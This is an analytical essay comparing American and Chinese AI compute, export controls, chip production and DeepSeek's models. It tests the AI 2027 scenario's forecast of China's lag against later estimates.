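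By the start of 2026, several American companies seemed to be competing for the lead, so the AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind going into 2027. In AI 2027, the other American companies were still about six months behind in July 2027, so DeepCent was the main competitor OpenBrain had to consider when it debated a pause. With two American rivals so close, OpenBrain would be under pressure to keep going even if China never stole a model. Washington could relieve this domestic pressure by regulating American companies, without an agreement with Beijing.

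## The compute gap, forecast and actual

Many readers of AI 2027 complained that it underrated China, citing the country's engineers, its power stations and DeepSeek. The AI Futures Project replied with *Why America Wins*, which uses compute to explain why China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028 in the scenario, even after stealing American algorithms and model weights.

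### From national shares to a close race

TSMC makes the best AI chips with equipment from the United States and its allies. This allowed Washington to cut off China's supply from 2022, although Chinese companies still got many of the chips through loopholes and smugglers. The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15% and the rest of the world 10%. It expected these shares to hold through 2027, after allowing for smuggling and for more production inside China.

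Two further estimates support that forecast. Export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and in 2025 those companies were reportedly spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones. Together, these estimates suggest that American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones (4 × 1.6). Since the existing ratio was 5 to 1, the gap would widen slightly.

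The group puts China only six months behind the United States, despite a fifth of the compute, because companies train models and no American company has more than a fraction of the national total. Google, probably the richest in compute, had about 15% of the world's supply and didn't use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and soon has 10% of world compute in one national project, while the leading American company grows to 15 or 20%.

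| Comparison | American share of world compute | Chinese share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole countries | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Google and DeepSeek, neither country pools | 15% | 1% | 15 to 1 |
| Leading projects, only China pools | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 to 1 |
| Leading projects, both countries pool two-thirds | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |

The ratio between the leading projects depends on how much of its country's compute each one has. In the third row, the Chinese project has two-thirds of China's chips, while the American leader has 20 to 27% of America's. As a result, the American leader has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, although America has five times as much as China. The fourth row is not in the essay, but it resembles the slowdown ending of AI 2027, in which Washington sells the compute of trailing American projects to OpenBrain. Once both countries pool their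 compute, China is as far behind as it was at the start.

The fictional race is therefore close because China centralises quickly while America barely does. The AI Futures Project assumes that the United States enforces its controls badly and that China pools nearly everything by 2027. It describes these assumptions as conservative, meaning generous to China. If any of them is wrong, the American lead grows.

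The ratio of 15 to 1 probably exaggerates what pooling would achieve, because DeepSeek is a small company and Alibaba or ByteDance probably has more chips. Google's figure also covers all the compute the company owns. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Google DeepMind gets only part of its parent's compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Comparing OpenAI with DeepSeek gives a ratio between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1.

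The essay doesn't show how a compute ratio translates into a lag in months, but a rough estimate is possible. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites research finding that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If both sides use the same methods, a project with half the compute should reach the same level about eight months later. A ratio of 1.5 to 1 gives a lag of just under five months, and 15 to 1 gives more than two and a half years.

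The conversion works fairly well for the scenario but badly for the real race. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026), an investor's summary of other people's research, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute. The institute calculates that this alone would give them a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese distillation of American models cuts the lead to about six and a half. That estimate uses test scores, so it mostly reflects released models. If it is roughly right, distillation already keeps China about as close as pooling does in the scenario, even though the compute ratio is near the unpooled 15 to 1.

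### Talent, leaks and electricity

China has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project doubts that this gives China an advantage, since America recruits from the whole world, but assumes for the sake of argument that China has two to four times as much talent. In the group's model of AI systems taking over research, 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, make progress only 25 times faster because they have to share the same chips for their experiments. By that measure, the group says, China's extra talent would make very little difference.

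If research speed rises with a fixed power of the number of researchers, a 25-fold speedup from 1,000 times the staff implies a power of about 0.47. Doubling the staff would then make research about 40% faster, and quadrupling it about 90% faster. The effect of staff numbers alone is probably smaller, since the model also improves the quality of the researchers. A gain of this size wouldn't make up for a fivefold shortage of compute, but it could make up for much of a shortage of 1.5 or 2 to 1, which is the gap in the group's main forecast.

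China's position in talent also appears to be improving. TIME cites an analysis of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States. Many leave for America, but the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. A Stanford analysis found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough had never left China to study or work. The essay relies on America's ability to recruit abroad, but a new $100,000 charge on visas for foreign talent makes recruiting harder.

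The AI Futures Project argues that nobody can keep algorithms secret for long, because companies learn from each other's papers and products and hire each other's researchers. Aschenbrenner wanted to stop this by locking down the laboratories. The AI Futures Project expects security to improve but thinks leaks will continue through 2027 and 2028, because researchers would resign if their employers moved them to a military base and took away their phones. Leaks make it hard for China to get ahead through better ideas. They also let Chinese companies use American ideas, which is a reason to expect a close race even if China never pools its chips.

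The essay concedes that China has a big advantage in electricity but argues that a country only needs the power if it has the chips. Heffernan (2026), in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, instead expects energy to decide the contest. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as America in 2025, and he cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be short of 49 gigawatts by 2028. But by his own estimate, all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2026. That estimate supports the AI Futures Project's argument, at least for China. The American shortfall is a better objection because it would come in the two years that matter most in the scenario.

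### The shares in 2025 and 2026

The essay's figures of 75% and 15% agree with *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 large systems. Such counts may miss a lot of Chinese hardware. The Federal Reserve (2026) used similar data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and money behind AI, and cautioned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

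Later research tracks where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 analysis of customs records and Chinese production. The analysis found that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports that America's share of new compute was 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the compute, because its chips were weaker.

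The supercomputer study and the customs analysis count different things, so their figures of 15% and 10% don't show that China's share has fallen. But the American share has risen within Epoch's own series, so the essay's forecast of stable shares was probably too favourable to China. With 10% of world compute, a Chinese project that pooled two-thirds of the national total would have just under 7%. An American leader with 15 to 20% would have 2.2 to 3 times as much, rather than 1.5 to 2 times.

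ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, is the most detailed count of China's compute supply. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same arithmetic.

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
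| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote use of data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's supply, which ChinaTalk puts at 20 million H100-equivalents. Without the compute rented abroad, the total is 1.8 million, or 9%, close to Epoch's figure. Much of the disagreement over whether China has 10% or 15% may therefore arise because some estimates count chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies use and others don't.

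A companion article in the newsletter started from the workloads that Chinese companies run and also arrived at 2.8 million chips. The match isn't strong confirmation, because those workloads accounted for only about 560,000 chips. ChinaTalk reached the total by assuming that a fifth of all Chinese AI chips are in use at any given moment. If the true share were 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

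AI 2027 predicted that China would have 3 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. That was a little high for chips inside China and about right if one includes those abroad.

Chinese officials and engineers give higher shares. The Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026) quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who puts China at 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States at 46%. He seems to mean computing of all kinds, not only AI chips. *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, cites a Chinese industry conference that put China's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The reported total equals between 1.3 and 2.6 million H100s,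 depending on the numerical precision used in the count. Nvidia alone will probably ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so this figure also implies that China's share of AI compute is far below a fifth.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Aschenbrenner left open how many AI chips SMIC could produce. *Why America Wins* argues that SMIC can't produce enough to matter by 2027 because it lacks extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Huawei's better chips relied on silicon from TSMC.

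Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about 4 to 1. The gap in computing power is much wider, because Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia now sells far more powerful chips. Measured in H100-equivalents, Epoch's estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty most favorable to Huawei, it would be about 6%.

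*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, forecast that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia in 2027 even under very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 2 million in 2026. Huawei's output would still be only about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing too. Epoch now believes that Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025.

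High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production. Huawei has depended on stockpiled and smuggled Korean memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Some of its 2026 chips already use slower memory. Defects at SMIC also limit supply. Heffernan cites CNAS estimates that only 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

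Aschenbrenner's argument about price has proved more accurate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the newest Ascend, assuming prices of about $40,000 and $20,000. That is not far from his factor of two to three. The two chips' memory can move about the same amount of data per dollar, which often matters more when a company runs a model for customers. China could probably afford the extra cost if its factories could make enough chips.

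Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, but its sites are still small. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Software is another problem. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

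### If AGI comes in the 2030s

The AI Futures Project concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI doesn't take over its own development until the 2030s. It thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement is mediocre. Strict controls on chip-making equipment and components might delay that until the late 2030s. China's advantage in electricity would also matter more by then.

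One of the people behind AI 2027 gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, in both compute and the best models, partly because China might have extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines by then. He wrote this in a reply to a reader of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post about Huawei's systems.

Epoch's research supports the first half of this story more than the second. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and SMIC to be unable to make chips denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent until the end of the decade. So the American advantage looks secure for 2027 and 2028, but ending its dependence on foreign technology would not be enough for China to catch up.

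The concession matters because AI progress has been slower than AI 2027 forecast. If it continues at 65% of the forecast pace, as it did in 2025, the events the scenario places in 2027 and 2028 would happen roughly between 2028 and the end of 2030. Those dates are still just inside the period in which *Why America Wins* expects compute to favour America, but a further delay of two or three years would put the events outside it.

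### Getting round the export controls

China's share depends heavily on how well the controls work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to insist there was no evidence of smuggling. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of the controls, told lawmakers that smuggling was "a fact", Quartz reported.

The best estimate of smuggled compute comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). *Diversion and resale* suggests that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the cases in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each probably sells. The range is wide because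 nobody knows what share of smuggling gets caught, and Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80% plausible.

Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, and Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips could explain the difference. Individual shipments are much harder to trace, but C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total (C4ADS 2026).

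The AI Futures Project calls better enforcement of chip export controls the most important thing Washington could do to win an AI race, and thinks a few hundred million dollars spent on it might decide the race. Ending all smuggling would have left China with about 6% of world compute at the end of 2025 instead of 9%. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent more than twice as much compute abroad as smugglers have brought in, and renting it has mostly been legal.

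The rented chips' distance from China probably doesn't make them unsuitable for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suspected it would. A run inside a single Malaysian data centre doesn't need a fast connection to Beijing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of China's main AI conference, reports that Chinese companies still train their best models this way, largely on recent Nvidia chips.

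Washington has begun to restrict this too. Wing VC, a venture capital firm, reports in *China's Open-Weight Takeover* that the Commerce Department extended its licensing rules in May 2026 to any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer is. The Straits Times reports in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* that on 16 November the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. Rented chips would be a weak basis for a project like the one in AI 2027, because Beijing can't move them to a secure site in China and Washington could press the owners to cut off access in a crisis.

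Policy on legal sales has gone back and forth. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an improved H100, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff and a cap at half the number of chips shipped to American customers. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Beijing limited imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were reportedly in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter the mainland.

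The reported 600,000 chips would add about a third to the compute inside China at the end of 2025, but that number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $20,000 each, the chips would cost $12 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, out of $107.6 billion from data centres worldwide (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales or the reported number is too high. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping any licensed chips of this generation to China. This puts the whole licensing agreement in doubt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

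AI 2027 depicts the United States withholding chips and China taking all it can get. In reality, in 2026 China turned away American chips that the United States was willing to sell, so part of its shortage was its own choice.

### Is compute the right explanation?

Some China specialists accept that the shortage is real but think Americans overstate its importance. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, a contributor to the conference report, calls it "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese companies have adapted by training models abroad, linking thousands of Huawei chips into one system and rewriting their software to suit those chips. Graylin acknowledges that these adaptations have drawbacks, especially the engineers' time they take up. People at the conference put Huawei about two generations behind. Graylin thinks the controls work in the narrow sense but encourage adaptations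 that will outlast them, so tightening them further would achieve less.

This is a fair description of how Chinese companies kept going until the summer of 2026. It is weaker as a forecast, because in November Washington acted against the most important adaptation, training on rented American chips. Egan also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

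In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), the economists Di Guo and Chenggang Xu argue that China's economy and institutions hold it back. They cite the same 75% and 15% figures as the AI Futures Project and agree that compute is fundamental, but say that an industrial revolution also needs customers. American employers want automation because wages are high, whereas China has deflation, high unemployment and too much industrial capacity, and the Party directs investment towards state projects. They think China can produce an occasional DeepSeek, as the Soviet Union produced Sputnik, but not the long series of innovations that would follow from open competition.

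Their claim that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism is doubtful, since very few people could vote in eighteenth-century Britain. The point about demand has better support. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Goldman Sachs, cited by Heffernan, projects 2026 capital spending of about $764 billion for the five largest American cloud companies and $102 billion for the main Chinese ones, a ratio of 7.5 to 1.

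The AI Futures Project's figures are consistent with this explanation. In its calculation, export controls raise the price of Chinese compute by a factor of 1.6, while lower spending cuts the amount of compute by a factor of 4. If Chinese companies spend less because AI earns them little, weak demand explains more of the gap than the controls do, but the controls explain most of it if the companies spend less because they can't get the chips.

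Evidence from the chip market suggests that the export controls are working, at least for now. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with Huawei's orders, and smuggled servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times their original price, a premium that companies with too few customers wouldn't pay.

Guo and Xu also address a broader subject than a race to AGI. Weak demand could deprive Chinese AI companies of revenue over a decade, but a government that urgently wanted AGI could pay for the chips itself, as Beijing does in AI 2027. It would struggle to find them, because SMIC and China's memory makers can't expand production quickly. For most of 2026, the fastest way to get more chips was to allow imports of the H200s that Washington had already approved for export.

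## DeepSeek's 2025 models and the measured gap

In the winter of 2024–25, DeepSeek, a Chinese company of about 150 people, released two models that seemed to show that a shortage of chips hardly mattered. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI for trading. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the company put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. R1, released in January 2025, was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its results were close to those of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, announced only four months earlier.

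Nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole an American model's weights, so the two models looked like a counterexample to AI 2027 when the scenario came out in April 2025.

### How V3 used fewer chips

DeepSeek (2024) reports that V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Much of the network consists of small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router picks 8 of 256 experts, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining DeepSeek's models. The model can therefore store a lot of knowledge while doing about an eighteenth of the arithmetic its full size would require.

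DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Less precise numbers can spoil a training run, so DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models and found that the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. DeepSeek also compressed the data a model stores about the text it has already processed. This cut the memory needed for that data by about 93%, so each chip could serve more users.

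Some of DeepSeek's engineering made up for export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American rules. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. V3's design required about as much time for exchanging data as for computing, so DeepSeek scheduled the two to run at the same time. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, because the links between machines were only about a third as fast as those inside them.

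Most of these ideas already existed. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google used experts in a translation model in 2020 and DeepSeek published its own version in January 2024, so the design was not "an out-of-the-blue breakthrough". DeepSeek's achievement was making many such savings work together in one very large model.

### How R1 learned to reason

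DeepSeek (2025) describes R1's training in *DeepSeek-R1*, which the journal Nature published after peer review. The company started with V3 before its final training and gave it mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program rewarded the correct ones, and the training method compared each answer's reward with the group's:

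advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25, so a correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problems. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the AIME, an American math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its own work.

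The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added example conversations and further rounds of training to produce R1, which scored 79.8% on the same competition. R1 still couldn't use a search engine or calculator, and was not much better than V3 at software engineering, because checking that kind of work takes too long for large-scale training by trial and error.

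How close R1 came to o1 depended partly on the test. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found R1 as good as o1 at reasoning but worse in many other cases. They also noted that a cheaper Google reasoning model, released a month before R1, beat R1 on the three tests Google reported but attracted almost no attention.

### What $6 million and $1.6 billion measure

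The smaller figure, $5.576 million, is the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3 multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says this excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries and R1's training. The figure measures the computing needed for the final run once DeepSeek knew what to do, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat it, but not the cost of starting an AI company and reaching the same point.

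The AI Futures Project contrasts this with $1.6 billion, which it gives as the probable real cost of training DeepSeek's model. That number comes from Patel and colleagues, but they use it for DeepSeek's total spending on servers. They estimate another $944 million for running them. The servers hold about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. DeepSeek shares them with High-Flyer, and they are used for trading, research and answering customers as well as training. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be about 4% of the total.

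Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* correctly reported the $1.6 billion as hardware costs, but compared it with the $6 million as if the two figures measured the same thing. The estimate may have changed, since OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a short summary of the SemiAnalysis article, gives $1.3 billion.

The two figures are compatible. Servers and running costs together come to about $2.5 billion, or $51,000 for each of the 50,000 chips. At that price, 2,048 chips cost about $104 million. V3's training used them for 57 days. If servers last four years and the running costs cover the same period, 57 days is about 4% of their life, so the training run's share is roughly $4 million, a little below DeepSeek's own figure.

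So the two numbers could both be right. If SemiAnalysis is about right, which outsiders can't easily check, the larger number shows that DeepSeek did not run on a small budget. Patel and colleagues say they are confident only that DeepSeek's hardware spending is well above $500 million.

### Do the models refute the compute argument?

The AI Futures Project replies that DeepSeek succeeded because it bought many chips just before the export controls took effect, and that such successes will now be harder. The first claim is only half right. High-Flyer did buy 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions, but DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which exist only because the controls were already in force. The early rules limited how fast chips could exchange data but not their computing speed, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around the limit. By January 2025, Chinese companies could legally buy only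 a weaker chip, the H20. V3 is therefore better evidence that the first controls were loose than that chips don't matter.

Another reply is that all developers need less compute over time to train a model of a given ability. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of four each year, and report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks the factor could be as high as ten. V3 allows a rough test. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of what AI 2027 attributes to GPT-4.

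V3 came out 21 months after OpenAI's GPT-4. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four a year, a developer in December 2024 would have needed about an eleventh of GPT-4's compute to match it. At the slower rate that Egan cites, a halving every eight months, it would have needed about a sixth, which is what DeepSeek used. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the slower trend. Whether it beat the faster one depends on how much better V3 was. Either way, the saving is much closer to normal progress than the comparison with American budgets made it seem.

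Amodei also argued in January 2025 that cheaper training would not lead companies to spend less, because more capable models are worth so much that companies put any savings into training bigger ones. This is the best reply on compute because DeepSeek publishes its methods. Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy those methods almost immediately, and a company with ten times as many chips can then apply them at ten times the scale. Amodei has a commercial interest in the matter, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting him.

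Following also costs less than leading. OpenAI had shown with o1 that training a model to reason at length would work, so DeepSeek didn't have to take the risk of finding out. Patel and colleagues add that the method was new in 2024, when small amounts of compute still produced large gains. They predicted that followers would need longer to catch up once the leaders had scaled it up.

These replies do less to defend the role of theft in AI 2027. If a follower can reproduce a new method within months from public hints and its own experiments, it can stay fairly close without stealing weights. American companies say that distillation helped too. AI 2027 partly allows for this, since it puts DeepCent only six months behind before the theft. In the scenario, the theft explains how a company with much less compute cuts that gap to two months and keeps it there while AI speeds up American research.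 DeepSeek came close to that once, with R1 and one new method. Its record since then is a better test of whether it could do so regularly.

### From V3.2 to V4

For most of 2025, DeepSeek improved its existing models. It updated V3 in March and R1 in May, and by September it was testing a version that could process long documents with less computation. Ordinary models compare each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. The new version used a lightweight component to score the earlier tokens, then ran the full comparison on only the 2,048 most relevant, which is less than 2% of a 128,000-token document.

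The finished model, V3.2, came out in December. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek, 2025) compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, and Google's newer Gemini 3.0 Pro. V3.2 roughly matched GPT-5 in mathematics (93.1% against 94.6% on the 2025 AIME) and in fixing software bugs (73.1% against 74.9%). Gemini was only slightly ahead on those two tests. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, Gemini scored 37.7%, GPT-5 26.3% and V3.2 25.1%.

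DeepSeek attributed the gap largely to compute. It said that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading American models because of "fewer total training FLOPs" (floating-point operations), and that open models in general had received too little compute in the later stages of training. DeepSeek had begun to increase that later-stage compute. The final stage of V3's training took less than 0.2% of the total chip-hours, whereas reinforcement learning for V3.2 used more than 10% as much compute as the main training run. But DeepSeek also wrote that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, because the closed ones were improving faster. Patel and colleagues had predicted something similar 11 months earlier.

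DeepSeek's complaint of a shortage is consistent with what its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said about chip bans. The company might exaggerate the shortage to excuse its results, but a company that wants customers has little reason to advertise that it is falling behind. V3.2's results also suggest a real limit. An experimental variant with longer reasoning reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and nearly equalled Gemini's rating on the programming site Codeforces. To do that, it used about 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000.

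DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in the spring of 2026. The larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek (2026) trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, the main training run took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3's but only half of AI 2027's figure for GPT-4, a model three years older. The later training stages would add to this. For very long texts, V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic as V3.2 for each new token and 10% as much memory.

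DeepSeek did repeat its success under tighter controls, though the AI Futures Project's reply might lead readers to expect otherwise. V4 didn't cause the same shock as R1, perhaps because it didn't come as close to the best American models as R1 had seemed to.

### Eight months or three to six?

DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro trails the leading models by about three to six months. It bases this on reasoning tests, where V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and slightly worse than GPT-5.4.

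The American government estimates a longer gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 Pro was still the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. The comparison covers only publicly released models.

CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

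p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then finds when an American model first reached the Chinese model's ability. On its published scale, every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scores 800 points, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scores 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

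| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished test) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly secret test) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

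V4 Pro is close to the American models on the published science, mathematics and bug-fixing tests, but far behind on the hacking challenges and the two tests that developers couldn't fully see in advance. It may have learned from published test questions in its training data. A less damaging explanation is that the easier tests no longer separate strong models, since every model in the table scores at least 90% on the last two tests listed. Either would make the lag look shorter on the tests DeepSeek chose than it really is.

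CAISI has an institutional interest in the answer, because its government is trying to keep China behind. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. However, it estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the test, and nobody outside CAISI can check the unpublished programming test. CAISI also chose to weight the five fields equally, and the lag would shrink with more weight on mathematics and grow with more on hacking.

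Similarly, DeepSeek claimed in December 2025 that V3.2 performed comparably to GPT-5, but by CAISI's measure no Chinese model reached that level until V4, about four months later. The Institute for Progress also used test scores and estimated a gap of six and a half months, which falls between DeepSeek's range for V4 and CAISI's figure. A gap of about six to eight months seems most reasonable for released models in the first half of 2026, with a longer gap for hacking.

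DeepSeek is no longer the only Chinese company whose models matter for measuring the gap. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. CAISI saw the release as a sign that more Chinese companies were reaching the level of the country's best models.

CAISI's chart shows the American lead staying at roughly eight months, while DeepSeek stated that the gap was widening. Both can be true, because CAISI's chart measures the gap in months and DeepSeek was describing the difference in ability. If American models improve faster than before, they make more progress in eight months, so the difference in ability can grow while the lag stays the same. The same thing happens to DeepCent in AI 2027.

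A steady lag of eight months is also much shorter than one would expect from the chip numbers alone. Something besides chips is keeping Chinese companies close, whether good engineering, published research or the outputs of American models.

### Released and internal models

AI 2027's lags are between internal models, while CAISI and DeepSeek compare released ones. If neither side's delay between finishing a model and releasing it changes much, the two lags are related in a simple way:

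internal lag = released lag + American delay − Chinese delay

If released Chinese models trail American ones by eight months, and American companies hold back their models for four months while Chinese companies hold back theirs for one, the internal lag would be eleven months. If both sides waited equally long, it would be eight. It would match AI 2027's six months in mid-2026 only if Chinese companies held back their models two months longer than American ones.

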